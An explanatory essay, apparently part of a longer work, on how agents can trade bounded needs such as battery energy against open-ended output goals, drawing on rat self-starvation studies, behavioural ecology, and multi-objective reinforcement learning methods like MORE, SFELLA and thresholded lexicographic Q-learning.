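If the rats were neglecting food to run, those that ran most should lose the most weight, but often they don't. In one of Boakes's experiments, eight rats fed wet mash ran just as much as eight fed dry food. Six of the rats on dry food met the rule for removal from the experiment (weighing 75 per cent or less of their starting weight on two successive days), but none of those on wet mash did. In another experiment, some rats had two weeks to get used to the short meals before they were given a wheel. They ran much more than rats that started both at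 once, yet they ate almost twice as much and lost weight more slowly. Rats fed at the start of the night, when rats normally eat, didn't starve themselves at all.

The main problem is that the rats eat too little in the time they have. A rat that usually eats several meals a night needs up to two weeks to learn to eat enough in one short session at midday, even without a wheel. Boakes thinks that the first spells in the wheel slow this learning by suppressing eating for some time afterwards. *Self-starvation*, a paper on feeding schedules, attributes the low intake to fullness. Rats recovered their intake more easily when the same total feeding time was split into shorter, more frequent meals, which suggests that the signal to stop eating ends a single long meal too early. Rats also run less and lose weight more slowly in a room at about 30°C than at the usual 20 to 22°C, perhaps because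 running helps a thin rat keep warm. Boakes concludes that several causes combine and that their relative importance is hard to establish.

So this is mostly a failure to regulate food intake under an odd schedule. It does bear on the design of agents in one way, though, because the more weight a rat has lost, the more it runs. Boakes suggests that running begins as a natural reaction to hunger, which would make sense if moving about helps an animal find food, but there is no food to find in a wheel. The equivalent in the packing robot would be a weight on output that went up whenever the battery ran low. A squared loss pulls a depleted agent back towards its set point more strongly the further it strays, whereas the rat's deficit strengthens the activity that competes with recovery. The rats can return to normal weight within days if the experimenters take away the wheel or end the food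 restriction.

### Earning more than one can eat

*Overearning* (Hsee, Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2013) tested whether people stop earning when they have enough. This is hard to judge in real life, since someone who works long hours may be saving for old age or for their children. The experiment, described in Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013), removed such reasons. Participants listened to piano music and could press a button to interrupt it with a noise like sawing wood. One group earned a chocolate for every 20 noises and the other for every 120. Participants then had a separate period for eating and could not take leftovers home.

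The high earners expected to eat 3.75 chocolates on average, according to HuffPost, but they earned 10.74 and ate 4.26. The low earners earned about 2.5, fewer than they expected to eat. From those averages, a high earner listened to roughly 215 noises and a low earner to roughly 300, so a sixfold difference in earning rate changed the amount of work by less than a third. A high earner who stopped after earning the number she ate would have listened to only about 85.

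The researchers call this mindless accumulation, meaning that people work until they feel tired rather than until they have enough. This is a different fault from letting a reward outweigh a need, because these participants seem not to have considered whether they wanted the extra chocolates.

Another experiment supports this reading. Participants earned jokes and had to get through all of them on a screen in three minutes. The best number to earn was about 6.6, because any more went by too fast to read. People who started straight away earned 11.3, while people who first thought about how many they wanted earned 6.9 and reported being happier. If the extra jokes had been worth the noise to them, thinking first should have made little difference. Hsee and colleagues also found that people were happier when an outside cap kept them from earning too much, which their own sense of enough had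 not done.

This is modest evidence about working life, because participants gave up a few minutes of music, not sleep or health, and may have pressed the button just to have something to do. Hsee doesn't claim the result applies directly outside the laboratory and hopes other researchers will run field experiments. The Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness* also reports the team's speculation that overearning is left over from times when people gathered resources to survive.

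### One currency for eating, hiding and breeding

If accumulating resources once kept people alive, an animal's needs and its open-ended goals may have served a common purpose. Behavioural ecologists, who study how natural selection shapes what animals do, have built this idea into their theory. John McNamara and Alasdair Houston argued in 1986 that any evolutionary explanation of behaviour needs a common currency for comparing the costs and benefits of different actions. Their currency is reproductive value, roughly the number of descendants an animal can expect to leave from now on. *A general framework for modelling trade-offs in adaptive behaviour*, by Houston, Fromhage and McNamara, uses it to compare effects on energy, injury, death and breeding.

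On this account, the objective needs no separate term for energy, because a dead animal can't reproduce. Even the set point can be derived by calculating expected offspring. Suppose a small bird will raise five young (an invented figure) if it lives until spring. With little fat it may not survive a cold night, but with too much it is slow to escape a hawk.

| Energy reserves | Chance of surviving the night | Chance of escaping the hawk | Expected young |
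|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 4.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 4.8 |
| 1.4 | 0.995 | 0.90 | 4.5 |

The bird does best at 1 and worse on either side, although the calculation includes no target. To an observer, the bird would look just like an agent with a need loss.

The weight on the need is no longer a fixed number, as it was for the packing robot. If the bird can expect ten young, the loss from letting its reserves fall to 0.6 doubles from about 0.35 to 0.7. Richer rewards or a change of units can leave a fixed w too small to protect the need. Both problems shrink in the common currency, because a change of units multiplies both sides of the comparison and a richer future increases the loss from dying by the same factor.

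### The more there is to lose

In 1994, the mathematical biologist Colin Clark derived what he called the asset-protection principle. Under this principle, according to *Asset protection in juvenile salmon* (Reinhardt, 2002), animals should become more averse to predation risk as they accumulate assets that will help them reproduce, but should generally accept more of that risk later in the feeding season.

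Both predictions follow from a short calculation. Suppose a young fish has built up assets worth x, all of which it loses if something eats it before it breeds. It can feed in a dangerous spot, which adds g to its assets but kills it with probability m. The risk is worth taking if

(1 − m) × (x + g) > x

With g = 2 and m = 0.01, a fish with x = 100 should take the risk, since 0.99 × 102 is about 101. A fish with x = 300 should refuse, since 0.99 × 302 is about 299. The two choices are equally good at x = 198.

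The time left in the season also affects how much a fish has to lose. Early on, a fish with assets of 100 might still expect to add 200 by feeding safely. Death would cost it all 300, so it should refuse the risk. If it still has 100 on the last day, it has only that 100 to lose and should accept. But its assets will usually have grown by then, which raises the amount at stake, so the theory can't predict the net effect without actual numbers.

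One test on wild birds went against the simple version. Gray jays store food, and Nevai and colleagues (2007) report that when jays chose between a reward and a more valuable but more dangerous one, they tended to become more willing to accept danger after an addition to their hoards. Under the simple version, they should have become more cautious because they had more to lose.

Nevai and colleagues looked for an explanation within the theory by modifying an existing model of how choices depend on an animal's state. Such an explanation could work because the fish calculation assumes that each unit of assets is worth as much as the last, which may be false for a winter hoard. Suppose a jay with a tiny hoard has a 20 per cent chance of surviving until spring, and one more load of food raises this to only 21 per cent. A 10 per cent risk of death is not worth taking for that load, since 0.9 ×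 21 is about 19, which is less than 20. With a subsidy, the jay might have a 30 per cent chance, and the same load might raise it to 45 per cent because the hoard would then nearly last the winter. The same risk is now worth taking, since 0.9 × 45 is about 41, which is more than 30. At 95 per cent, the jay has little left to gain and should be cautious again.

This saves the theory but makes it harder to test. If more assets can make an animal either bolder or more careful, depending on a curve that nobody has measured, then neither result is strong evidence against the common currency. The calculation is better as a guide to what a well-adapted animal would do than as a proven description of what animals do.

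An animal also doesn't have to compute reproductive value to behave as if it did. Shizgal's common scale is in the rat's brain, while McNamara and Houston's is reproductive value, which natural selection acts on. The two presumably matched well enough in the conditions where rats evolved. They no longer match when an electrode stimulates the brain, because the current scores very high on the brain's scale but doesn't increase the number of descendants. A reward that a designer writes for a machine can differ from the designer's purpose in the same way.

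### When future output protects a need

Using a common currency for the packing robot would mean dropping the need loss and letting the robot look after its battery for the sake of future boxes. Suppose it packs 100 boxes a day, an empty battery would disable it permanently, and it is offered 150 extra boxes today if it drains its battery. With a year of work ahead, it should refuse, because accepting would lose it more than 36,000 boxes overall. This result requires no weight.

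The protection disappears as the end approaches. On the second-to-last day, the robot has only 100 future boxes to lose, so it takes the 150. Adult Pacific salmon similarly stop feeding as they swim upriver to spawn, and die soon afterwards.

An agent that discounts the future heavily acts as if its end were always near. With a discount factor of 0.9 a day, moving 100 boxes every day forever, starting tomorrow, is worth only 900 boxes today, so the robot would give up all of that future work to move 1,000 extra boxes today. Heavy discounting may also partly explain why the rats with electrodes don't eat. Even a rat that wanted only current should eat, because it has to stay alive to keep pressing the lever. But rats value rewards less when they are delayed, and the next burst of current comes immediately.

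The damage also has to reduce output enough to outweigh the offer. If someone recharges the empty robot and it misses only one day, neglect loses it 100 boxes, so it will accept any offer above 100. Or suppose the motors work as well at n = 0.3 as at n = 1. Future output then gives the robot a reason to stay above 0.3 but not to go higher, even if the owner chose the set point of 1 to make the battery last. People can be in a similar position when they work nearly as well on too little sleep, at least for a while.

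Finally, the need may belong to someone else, such as the patients in a heated room. A cold room doesn't slow the packing, so the robot has no reason to keep them warm, however far ahead it plans. Animals do meet the needs of their own young, but only because the young count toward the animal's fitness. For the patients, the designer has to include the room's temperature in the robot's score and decide how to combine it with the number of boxes packed.

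## Can a transform that favours the worst-met objective protect the needs?

A transform can protect the needs if it gives the most weight to the worst-met objective. Under a plain logarithm, an extra box is worth the same to the agent whether its battery is full or nearly flat. A soft-minimum instead gives a need more weight as the agent neglects it. This protection can be strong enough that no amount of output outweighs the need. However, it depends heavily on the units of each objective, and it can work against the needs if the output score falls below zero.

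### Minus a sum of exponentials

Matthias Rolf of Oxford Brookes University proposed a transform of this kind in 2020 and called it Multi-Objective Reward Exponentials, or MORE. The agent estimates, separately for each objective, the total discounted reward V that it can expect. It then chooses the action with the highest score, where

score = −(exp(−V₁) + exp(−V₂) + …)

A small improvement in an objective with value V raises the MORE score by exp(−V) times the size of the improvement. That weight is 1 when V = 0, about 7.4 when V = −2 and about 0.14 when V = 2. Suppose one plan gives two objectives values of 0 and 10, and another gives them 2 and 2. A sum with equal weights ranks the first plan higher, by 10 to 4. MORE ranks the balanced plan higher, scoring it −0.27 against −1.00 for the first. With two objectives, MORE gives the same ranking as the lower of the two values minus a correction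 of at most 0.69, which is why it counts as a soft-minimum.

For the packing robot, let the value of the need be minus its loss, −10 × (n − 1)², and let the value of output be x. The score is then

−exp(10 × (n − 1)²) − exp(−x)

With a full battery and no boxes, this score is −2. Raising x from zero to infinity removes the second term and brings the score to −1, so boxes can add at most 1 point. Emptying the battery loses about 22,025 points. The robot won't let its energy fall below about 0.74 for any number of boxes. MORE therefore protects the need in the same way as a cap on output, by bounding the open-ended goal.

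In *Priority-objective reinforcement learning*, Al-Husaini and Rolf (2021) gave some objectives priority over others by adding a constant c for each objective and replacing exp(−V) with exp(−(V − c)). They called the result C-MORE, for conditional MORE. They call c a threshold constant, although improvements beyond it still count. With c = 5 on the need, c = 0 on output and both values at zero, a small improvement in the need has a weight of e⁵, about 148, against 1 for output. The largest energy shortfall that infinite output can offset shrinks from 0.26 to 0.026.

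Al-Husaini and Rolf describe c = 5 as requiring the agent to build up a value of 5 on the first objective before the others become equally important. That works for an objective whose value can reach 5, but the value of a need with a set point is at most zero, when n is exactly 1. The robot can never make up the artificial deficit of 5, so the constant acts as a permanent 148-fold weight on the need.

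### Curiosity against energy and health

*Getting Priorities Right* (Al-Husaini and Rolf, 2022) tested C-MORE on agents with a reward for curiosity. Designers often add this reward to make an agent explore, and the total reward can grow for as long as the agent runs. But an agent that explores too much may run out of power. For example, a drone may go looking for new charging stations and never get back.

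Al-Husaini and Rolf tested C-MORE and a weighted sum in two grid worlds, one of 7 by 7 squares and one of 7 by 20. The agent began in an isolated corner with few resources, and every move took 0.1 from its energy. Some squares restored energy or physical health, others damaged them, and the richest squares lay far from the start. The curiosity reward was higher for squares the agent had rarely visited, and a cap kept it below about 7.9 per step. Half the tests added energy and health into one objective, and the other half kept them separate. C-MORE had a constant of 5 on each of these objectives and 0 on curiosity. They ran each method ten times in each test, for 100,000 steps a run.

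The table shows how much of the time each need had a clearly negative reward total.

| World | Need | Weighted sum | C-MORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Energy and health combined | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| Small | Energy | 96.5% | 1.7% |
| Small | Health | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| Large | Energy and health combined | 91.4% | 2.2% |
| Large | Energy | 96.8% | 9.9% |
| Large | Health | 57.5% | 2.2% |

The C-MORE agents still explored. In the small world they found the three richest squares faster and more consistently than the weighted-sum agents, and in the large world both kinds of agent explored about equally well. Al-Husaini and Rolf attribute most of C-MORE's remaining negative spells to early exploration, when the agent hasn't yet learned which squares are dangerous.

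The gap is large, but some of it may come from the weights. Al-Husaini and Rolf give no values for the weights in the sum and report no search for better ones, while C-MORE had a 148-fold priority built in. Heavier weights on energy and health would presumably have narrowed the gap. Energy and health are also not needs in the full sense, because the agent always gains from having more of them. The tests therefore show C-MORE keeping two ordinary rewards from going negative while a third accumulates, which is only half of what a set point requires. Al-Husaini and Rolf also note that they tried only one form of curiosity and a limited range of constants.

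### Letting large gains count

MORE protects the need by making the agent nearly indifferent to output. Once the robot has 10 boxes, all the boxes it could still pack are together worth 0.00005 points. The robot will hardly respond if its owner offers a million boxes for a trivial amount of energy.

Smith and colleagues, whose squared rule appeared earlier, designed another function to fix this. They call it SFELLA, short for split-function exp-log loss aversion. It treats values above and below zero differently:

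f(V) = ln(V + 1) if V is above 0
f(V) = 1 − exp(−V) otherwise

The agent adds up f(V) over its objectives. For losses, SFELLA equals MORE plus 1, and the added 1 doesn't affect any choice. For gains, SFELLA is a logarithm, so it has no upper limit. A value of 1,000 is worth 6.9 under SFELLA and 1.0 under MORE, while a value of −10 is worth about −22,025 under both.

In the running example, the robot will now drain its battery only if ln(1 + x) exceeds 22,025, which takes a number of boxes with more than 9,500 digits. If output grows by 10 per cent a step only under neglect, and the loss counts once, neglect still becomes worthwhile after about 231,000 steps, compared with 105 for the plain logarithm. An unbounded objective will eventually outweigh a bounded need under SFELLA too, but in most settings that point is so distant that it hardly matters.

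In ordinary work, the rules differ less. Suppose a robot can pack 100 boxes on a full charge, starts at n = 1 and has no charger. The table shows where it stops under each rule with w = 10.

| Rule | Boxes packed | Final energy |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 100 | 0 |
| Plain logarithm on output | 22 | 0.78 |
| SFELLA | 18 | 0.82 |
| MORE | 5 | 0.95 |
| C-MORE, with c = 5 on the need | 1 | 0.99 |

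Smith and colleagues compared SFELLA with MORE in Rolf's foraging task, which has three squares in a row. At each step, the food square gives 0.1 food and takes away 0.09 drink, the drink square gives 0.02 drink and takes away 0.018 food, and the empty square between them takes away a little of both. An agent using a plain sum stays at one resource, while MORE and SFELLA agents move back and forth to balance the two.

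Smith and colleagues then added a fourth square that gives gold. Gold never runs down, but each step spent collecting it uses up 0.018 food and 0.09 drink, so it is an open-ended goal that competes with the other two. When the square gave 0.1 gold per step, both agents stood on it in only about 0.08 per cent of steps. They then doubled the yield repeatedly, up to 1.6. At that yield, the SFELLA agent spent 258 of the last 5,000 steps on gold and the MORE agent spent 40, which works out at about 413 units of gold against 64.

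The MORE agent's visits to the gold square peaked when the square gave between 0.2 and 0.4 per step, and fell as the yield rose further. A richer square brings the agent close to its ceiling of satisfaction in fewer steps, after which the lost food and drink matter more than further gold. SFELLA's visits were levelling off by a yield of 1.6, and Smith and colleagues suspect that they would also fall at higher yields.

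They consider the shortfall small. At the highest yield, the SFELLA agent averaged about −2 in food and drink over each 1,000 steps while gathering close to 100 gold. I expect most owners would accept that trade once, but a steady −2 would eventually empty any real store of food. The agent's record of past rewards in this task fades by 1 per cent a step, so a deficit from 500 steps earlier has almost no influence on what it does next. A small deficit can therefore continue without the agent ever treating it as serious.

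### The exponent depends on the units

In a weighted sum, doubling the weight on the need doubles the output required to outweigh it. With an exponential transform, the weight is in the exponent, so doubling it can increase the required output far more. The table shows how many boxes a robot starting with none must be able to gain before it will empty its battery, for different weights w on the need loss before the transform.

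| Weight w | Plain logarithm | SFELLA | MORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | never |
| 2 | 7 | 595 | never |
| 3 | 20 | 194 million | never |
| 10 | about 22,000 | over 9,500 digits | never |

SFELLA makes the need practically safe at w = 3, but at w = 1 five boxes are enough for the agent to drain the battery. MORE has a similar threshold at w = 0.69, below which output can outweigh the need. A designer who measures energy in different units or guesses the weight can cross such a threshold by accident.

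Some soft-minimums make this dependence explicit. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) describes a version that averages the objectives after giving each a weight of exp(−α × its value), where α sets how sharply the average leans towards the worst. Take two objectives with values 0 and 2. At α = 0.1 the result is 0.90, close to the plain average of 1. At α = 1 it is 0.24, and at α = 10 it is almost exactly 0, the minimum. Multiplying both rewards by 10 sharpens the formula just as much as raising α tenfold. (This version also has an odd property that MORE lacks. With α = 1 and one objective at 0, raising the other beyond about 1.3 lowers the score, so the agent would do better to leave boxes unpacked.)

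The rescaling experiments of Smith and colleagues show the same asymmetry in trained agents. In one of their worlds, the agent carries bottles to a destination and may drop and break some. SFELLA averaged 6.5 on the overall score during learning, compared with 1.5 for the plain sum. Multiplying the performance reward by 100 left SFELLA at 6.4, because a logarithm is barely sensitive to the units of large gains. Multiplying the alignment reward by 100 lowered its score to −3.5, probably because the exponential turned every dropped bottle into a very large penalty. In the world with the doors, SFELLA averaged 4.4 with the original rewards and −0.6 when the alignment reward was divided by 100.

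SFELLA did worse in the world with the box in the corner, averaging about −10, little better than the sum's −15. It scored 10.9 there once alignment counted ten times as much. A method with a threshold on the alignment reward scored 10.8 in that world without any rescaling, although its threshold had been tuned to suit these tasks. Smith and colleagues had predicted that SFELLA would cope better than the threshold method when rewards changed scale, but they found mixed support.

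So Al-Husaini and Rolf may be too generous to MORE with constants. They criticise a plain sum and two other older methods for depending strongly on the exact reward values chosen at design time, but report that MORE with constants did adequately in every case they tried. That may be because its rewards were on a suitable scale. Smith and colleagues designed SFELLA for values mostly between −3 and 3, and suggest multiplying each objective by a constant so that its average distance from zero is 1, though they did not test this. This rescaling would move the running example's worst loss from −10 to a much milder value, which makes learning easier but also removes most of the protection in the table's last row.

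### When output falls below zero

Everything so far assumes that the output score starts at zero and rises, but many performance scores can go negative. An agent can go into debt or lose points for a late delivery, and in the test worlds of Smith and colleagues it loses a point of performance for every step it takes.

Pihlakas wants the agent to balance several objectives, which requires concave functions, whose slope never increases as the objective improves. An exponential loss is concave, so it is a natural choice for performance losses too. But he warns that, without care, those losses might dominate the deviations in the needs and cause runaway behaviour, and he raises this as an open problem for his own approach.

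A worked example supports his claim. Suppose the owner measures output against a quota of 20 boxes, so the robot starts the day at −20. Under SFELLA or MORE, packing the first box raises the score by e²⁰ − e¹⁹, about 307 million, while draining the battery completely lowers it by 22,025. The gain is almost 14,000 times the loss, so the robot will drain its battery to pack a single box. This happens whenever the robot is 11 or more boxes short.

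The quota would not change how a weighted sum ranks the plans, since it subtracts 20 from every plan's output. In MORE, the quota has the same effect as a priority constant of 20 on output. Giving the need a constant c of 5 helps only a little, as the robot will now drain its battery for one box when it is 16 boxes short of the quota instead of 11. Each unit of c protects the need against one more box of shortfall.

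The need loss also has a maximum, while a debt can keep growing. The transform makes unlimited gains harmless, but it gives unlimited losses far more weight than they had in the plain sum, where a shortfall of 20 boxes would have counted no more than a profit of 20 boxes.

A designer can avoid much of this by choosing the zero point so that output never falls below it, such as by counting boxes packed instead of boxes missing. If losses are unavoidable, as with money, the designer can make the transform for output linear below zero and logarithmic above. That function is still concave, since its slope is 1 for losses and shrinks for gains. The robot at −20 would then value its next box at 1 point, and it would empty its battery only if doing so could avert a shortfall of more than 22,025 boxes. The needs keep their exponential losses, so they grow urgent much faster than output does. Treating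 needs and performance differently gives up something Smith and colleagues liked about SFELLA, which is that the designer need not say in advance which objective should come first.

### When every option has something against it

Strong aversion to losses can also stop an agent from doing anything, which Smith and colleagues call decision paralysis. With enough objectives, every available action may make at least one of them worse, and doing nothing then scores best. For example, if an agent has ten objectives at zero, an action might raise nine of them by 0.5 and lower the tenth by 2.5. A plain sum gives the action +2. SFELLA gives it 3.6 for the gains and −11.2 for the loss, so the agent rejects the action.

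They propose that the agent ask a person for help when the transformed score vetoes an action that a plain sum would have chosen and no other usable plan exists. When the two scores agree, even on doing nothing, the agent doesn't need to ask. The rule is attractive because it picks out the cases in which the transform causes the inaction, but it could also produce many questions. The C-MORE robot in the table above stops after one box, while a plain sum would have it pack 99 more, so it would have to ask its owner for help almost immediately.

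Needs make paralysis less likely because most of them get worse while the agent waits. As a battery drains, the growing weight on energy should eventually make a trip to the charger the best choice, unless the trip threatens another need as badly. If the charger is in a cold place, an agent whose energy and temperature are both at risk may still hesitate until one of them reaches a dangerous level.

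### Objectives squeezed between 0 and 1

The experiments above used small worlds in which an agent can keep a table of every state. For simulated robots, which need neural networks, El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso (2025), in *Closing the intent-to-behavior gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic*, developed a related approach. The designer first expresses each objective as a fulfillment, a number from 0 (complete failure) to 1 (complete success). The agent then combines its expected long-run fulfillments with a power mean:

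M = ((f₁^p + f₂^p + … + f_k^p) / k)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the power mean is the ordinary average. As p falls, the result moves towards the lowest fulfillment. It equals the geometric mean at p = 0 and approaches the minimum as p goes to minus infinity. For objectives that the agent must meet together, the method requires p to be 0 or less.

With p = 0 and two objectives, M is the square root of the product of their fulfillments. If the robot's energy fulfillment is 1 − (n − 1)², where n is its battery level, a permanently empty battery makes M zero whatever the output, so energy doesn't need a large weight to guarantee this. But a full battery with no boxes also makes M zero, and a robot with little output will give up a lot of energy to get more. If letting n fall from 1 to 0.1 would raise its output fulfillment from 0.1 to 0.9, the robot would do it, because M would rise from 0.32 to 0.41.

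El Mabsout and colleagues set priorities with an offset δ, which raises the baseline of the less important objective by replacing its fulfillment f with (f + δ) / (1 + δ). With an offset of 0.5, output fulfillments of 0.1 and 0.9 become 0.40 and 0.93. The same trade now lowers M from 0.63 to 0.42, so the robot refuses it. In a simulated lunar lander, they apply the same offset to fuel saving so that the agent learns to land first.

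They also prove a lower bound on each objective's fulfillment for a given combined score. With two objectives and p = −2, a combined score of 0.9 guarantees at least 0.82 on each. (The paper gives 0.38 for this example, but that is the guarantee for a combined score of 0.5.) For the robot, a fulfillment of 0.82 means that energy is within about 0.42 of the set point. The bound does not guarantee that the agent will reach a combined score of 0.9. If it can reach only 0.5, it may leave its energy as low as 0.21.

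To turn output into a fulfillment, the designer must also decide what counts as complete success, so an open-ended goal has to become bounded before the method can start. For example, they might use x / (100 + x), a cap of the kind discussed earlier.

The experiments give encouraging results on learning. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the new method reached a reward of 2,000 after 27,400 steps of practice. The older method it builds on took 154,400 steps, and CrossQ, a recent method designed to learn from little practice, took 66,600. El Mabsout and colleagues also trained the same algorithm with and without the logic, ten times each. After 48,000 steps, the agents with the logic averaged 2,289 on Hopper's original reward and those without it averaged 750. Many of the agents without it had learned to stand still, because the original reward is a sum that includes a point for every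 step spent upright. With the logic, standing still has a fulfillment of 0.000038, because an agent has to move as well as stay upright.

The Hopper agents kept their balance but ignored the performance objective, which is the opposite of neglecting a need, and the soft-minimum got them moving. *AETDICE* (2026) comes closer to testing the neglect of a need. It scored a simulated two-legged walker on the distance it covered relative to the energy it used. When scored on efficiency alone, the walker often collapsed because it saved energy at the expense of staying upright. Adding a safety term through a concave function prevented the collapses and kept the efficiency. This compares a score with a safety term to one without, so it doesn't show whether a weighted sum of the same two terms would have done as well.

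These transforms make learning harder because the agent has to estimate its objectives from experience, and applying a curved function to noisy estimates introduces bias. Suppose the true value of a need is 0, but half the estimates are −1 and half are +1. The estimates are correct on average, but the average of exp(−V) is 1.54 instead of 1, so the agent puts too much weight on the need. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the slow learning of earlier methods to this kind of bias. It presents a method that removes the slowdown, so that halving the error in the final policy takes about four times as much experience, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

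Biased errors are more dangerous to the needs. Learning agents of this type tend to overestimate how well they will do, and an agent that overestimates its energy fulfillment will turn to output too early. In a Hopper test designed to provoke such errors, El Mabsout and colleagues found an average error of 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training the estimates partly on the rewards the agent had received cut the error to about 0.15. That is still large for a battery, since a robot that estimates a true fulfillment of 0.80 as 0.95 is at n = 0.55 but acts as if it were at 0.78.

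## Can a need be given strict priority over performance?

A designer can give a need strict priority by ranking the objectives instead of adding them up. Under this rule, called lexicographic priority, the agent compares two plans on the need first and considers output only if they tie. No amount of output can then make up for leaving the need worse met. Counting output in items instead of boxes doesn't affect the choice either, because the agent never converts output into energy.

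No fixed weight can give a need strict priority over performance when output has no limit. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives Asimov's three laws of robotics as a familiar example of rules with a strict order of priority that a designer can't easily turn into a single reward.

Under strict priority, the agent may never get to work. Suppose the packing robot is fully charged at n = 1, and packing one box would lower its charge to 0.9999. That would raise the need loss by 0.0000001, so the robot prefers to stay at the charger. It would still prefer to stay if it could pack a million boxes with the same amount of energy. Since energy can take any value between 0 and 2, two plans almost never have exactly the same need loss, so output almost never affects the choice.

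### Counting the need only up to a threshold

The usual fix is to stop counting a need once it is met. *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gabor, Kalmar and Szepesvari, 1998) illustrates this with a hungry ass standing halfway between two plates of food. If it walks to one plate, someone may steal the other, and since it won't risk losing either, it stays put and starves. The paper's compromise is to count food only up to the critical amount that keeps the ass alive, and then to prefer whichever policy loses the fewest plates. The paper points out that a lower-ranked objective is useful only if several policies tie for best on the higher one, and capping the count creates those ties.

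For the packing robot, let the value of the need be minus its loss, as before, and choose a threshold of −0.4, which corresponds to an energy level of 0.8 or 1.2. The robot compares plans on

min(threshold, value of the need)

and uses output to choose between plans that tie. Suppose it has three actions.

| Action | Final energy | Boxes | Value of the need | min(−0.4, value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
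| Stay at the charger | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Pack a short shift | 0.85 | 3 | −0.225 | −0.4 |
| Pack until empty | 0 | 1,000 | −10 | −10 |

With a weighted sum, the robot chooses the third action, which scores 990. With strict priority and no threshold, it chooses the charger. With the threshold, the charger and the short shift tie at −0.4, so the robot chooses the short shift, which packs 3 boxes while the charger packs none. It would make the same choice if the 1,000 boxes were a billion.

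When the robot can meet the threshold, the rule works like an ordinary constraint that energy must stay between 0.8 and 1.2. The two differ when it can't, for example when a broken charger leaves only plans that end with energy at 0.7 or 0.6. Neither plan satisfies the constraint, but the lexicographic rule still ranks 0.7 above 0.6, whatever the output of each plan. Skalse and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer ranking when designers want an agent to be as safe as possible but don't know in advance how safe it can be.

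A threshold on an average also allows some gambling. In reinforcement learning, a plan's value is the average over its possible outcomes. A plan with a 4 per cent chance of an empty battery and otherwise no loss has a value of −0.4, so it passes the same threshold as a steady level of 0.8. If the risky plan yields more boxes, the robot will choose it.

### Learning the ranking from experience

Gabor and colleagues also proposed a method, now known as thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, for learning such a policy. It extends Q-learning, a standard method in which the agent keeps a table estimating the total discounted reward that follows each action in each state. After each step, the agent moves its estimate for the action it took towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. This works because of the Bellman equation, which holds that the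 best total from one state equals the next reward plus the discounted best total from the next state.

With a need ranked above output, the method goes as follows.

1. The agent keeps one table for the need and another for output.
2. In each state, it cuts every estimate for the need down to the threshold if it is higher, and keeps only the actions that tie for the best result.
3. Among those actions, it takes the one with the highest estimate for output, apart from occasional random actions to explore.
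4. It then updates both tables. For the need, it moves the estimate towards the reward plus the discounted best clipped estimate in the next state, and clips the result again. For output, it considers only those actions in the next state that survive the need's filter.

The restriction on the output table in step 4 is easy to miss. Without it, the robot would value a state as if it could drain its battery there, although the need forbids that.

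Gabor and colleagues used a related learning method to test ranked objectives on noughts and crosses, where the learner's first aim was not to lose and its second was to finish quickly. It avoided defeat in 85 to 100 per cent of the endings it could reach, compared with 73 to 76 per cent for a learner with only the first aim. But the second aim helped mostly by making the learner try new moves, and the single-aim learner did about as well once it used a standard method of exploring.

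Vamplew, Foale and colleagues applied rankings of this kind to side effects in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (2021). Their agent has one reward for its task and another for leaving its surroundings undisturbed, and they compared several ways of ranking the two. According to Smith and colleagues, thresholds could produce policies that balanced both objectives, but during learning the agent sometimes stopped doing anything useful when the risk of crossing the threshold was too high.

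The 2021 experiments also exposed a problem with noisy estimates. A small error changes a weighted sum only slightly, but near a threshold it can change which actions the agent considers. If the true value of the need after some action is −0.41 and the agent's estimate is −0.39, the action passes the threshold, and the agent may choose it for a trivial gain in output. *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) lists sensitivity to overestimation among the general problems of methods that learn values for several objectives.

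With clipping, a small estimation error can also make a safe state appear to fall short of the threshold. In *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Czarnecki (2018) calculate how much error the update can tolerate before this happens. With a threshold of −0.4 and a discount factor of 0.99, the margin is about 0.004. A neural network's estimates are unlikely to be that accurate.

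### Why the Bellman equation fails

The clipped method would be wrong even with perfect estimates, because clipping invalidates the equation it relies on. Suppose the robot's need loss counts at every step, and the threshold of −0.4 applies to the total. A shift takes the robot to 0.85 for one step, after which it recharges and stays at 1. Ignoring discounting, the true total is −0.225, which meets the threshold. But the update first clips the value of the recharged state from 0 to −0.4, then adds −0.225 and gets −0.625, so the robot wrongly rejects the shift.

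Li and Czarnecki point out that, in general, the clipped recursion gives a value no greater than the true one, while the original method treats the two as equal. Gabor and colleagues knew that they had only a lower bound. They noted that a policy whose lower bound reaches the threshold also reaches it in truth, but that the method may miss the best policies.

Li and Czarnecki leave the estimates unclipped and accept any action whose value is within a fixed slack of the best. This removes the pessimism, but the agent still does not track how much of its allowance it has already used. Suppose the robot has a total allowance of 0.4 for the day and a morning shift uses 0.225 of it. An identical afternoon shift again has a value of −0.225 from that point on, so it looks acceptable, even though it brings the day's total to −0.45 and exceeds the allowance. The right choice in the afternoon depends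 on what happened in the morning, but the Bellman equation assumes that the current state contains everything relevant.

Small allowances can add up under Li and Czarnecki's rule, where the total shortfall can be as large as the slack divided by (1 − discount factor). With a slack of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the shortfall can reach 10, a hundred times the slack allowed at each choice. A designer could add the loss so far to the agent's state, which makes the equation valid again but greatly enlarges the table the agent has to learn.

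Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, looked for tasks on which these methods fail. Earlier work had already found that they fail when the top-ranked objective gives rewards throughout the task, not just at the end. A need with a set point does this, since the robot can lose points at every step.

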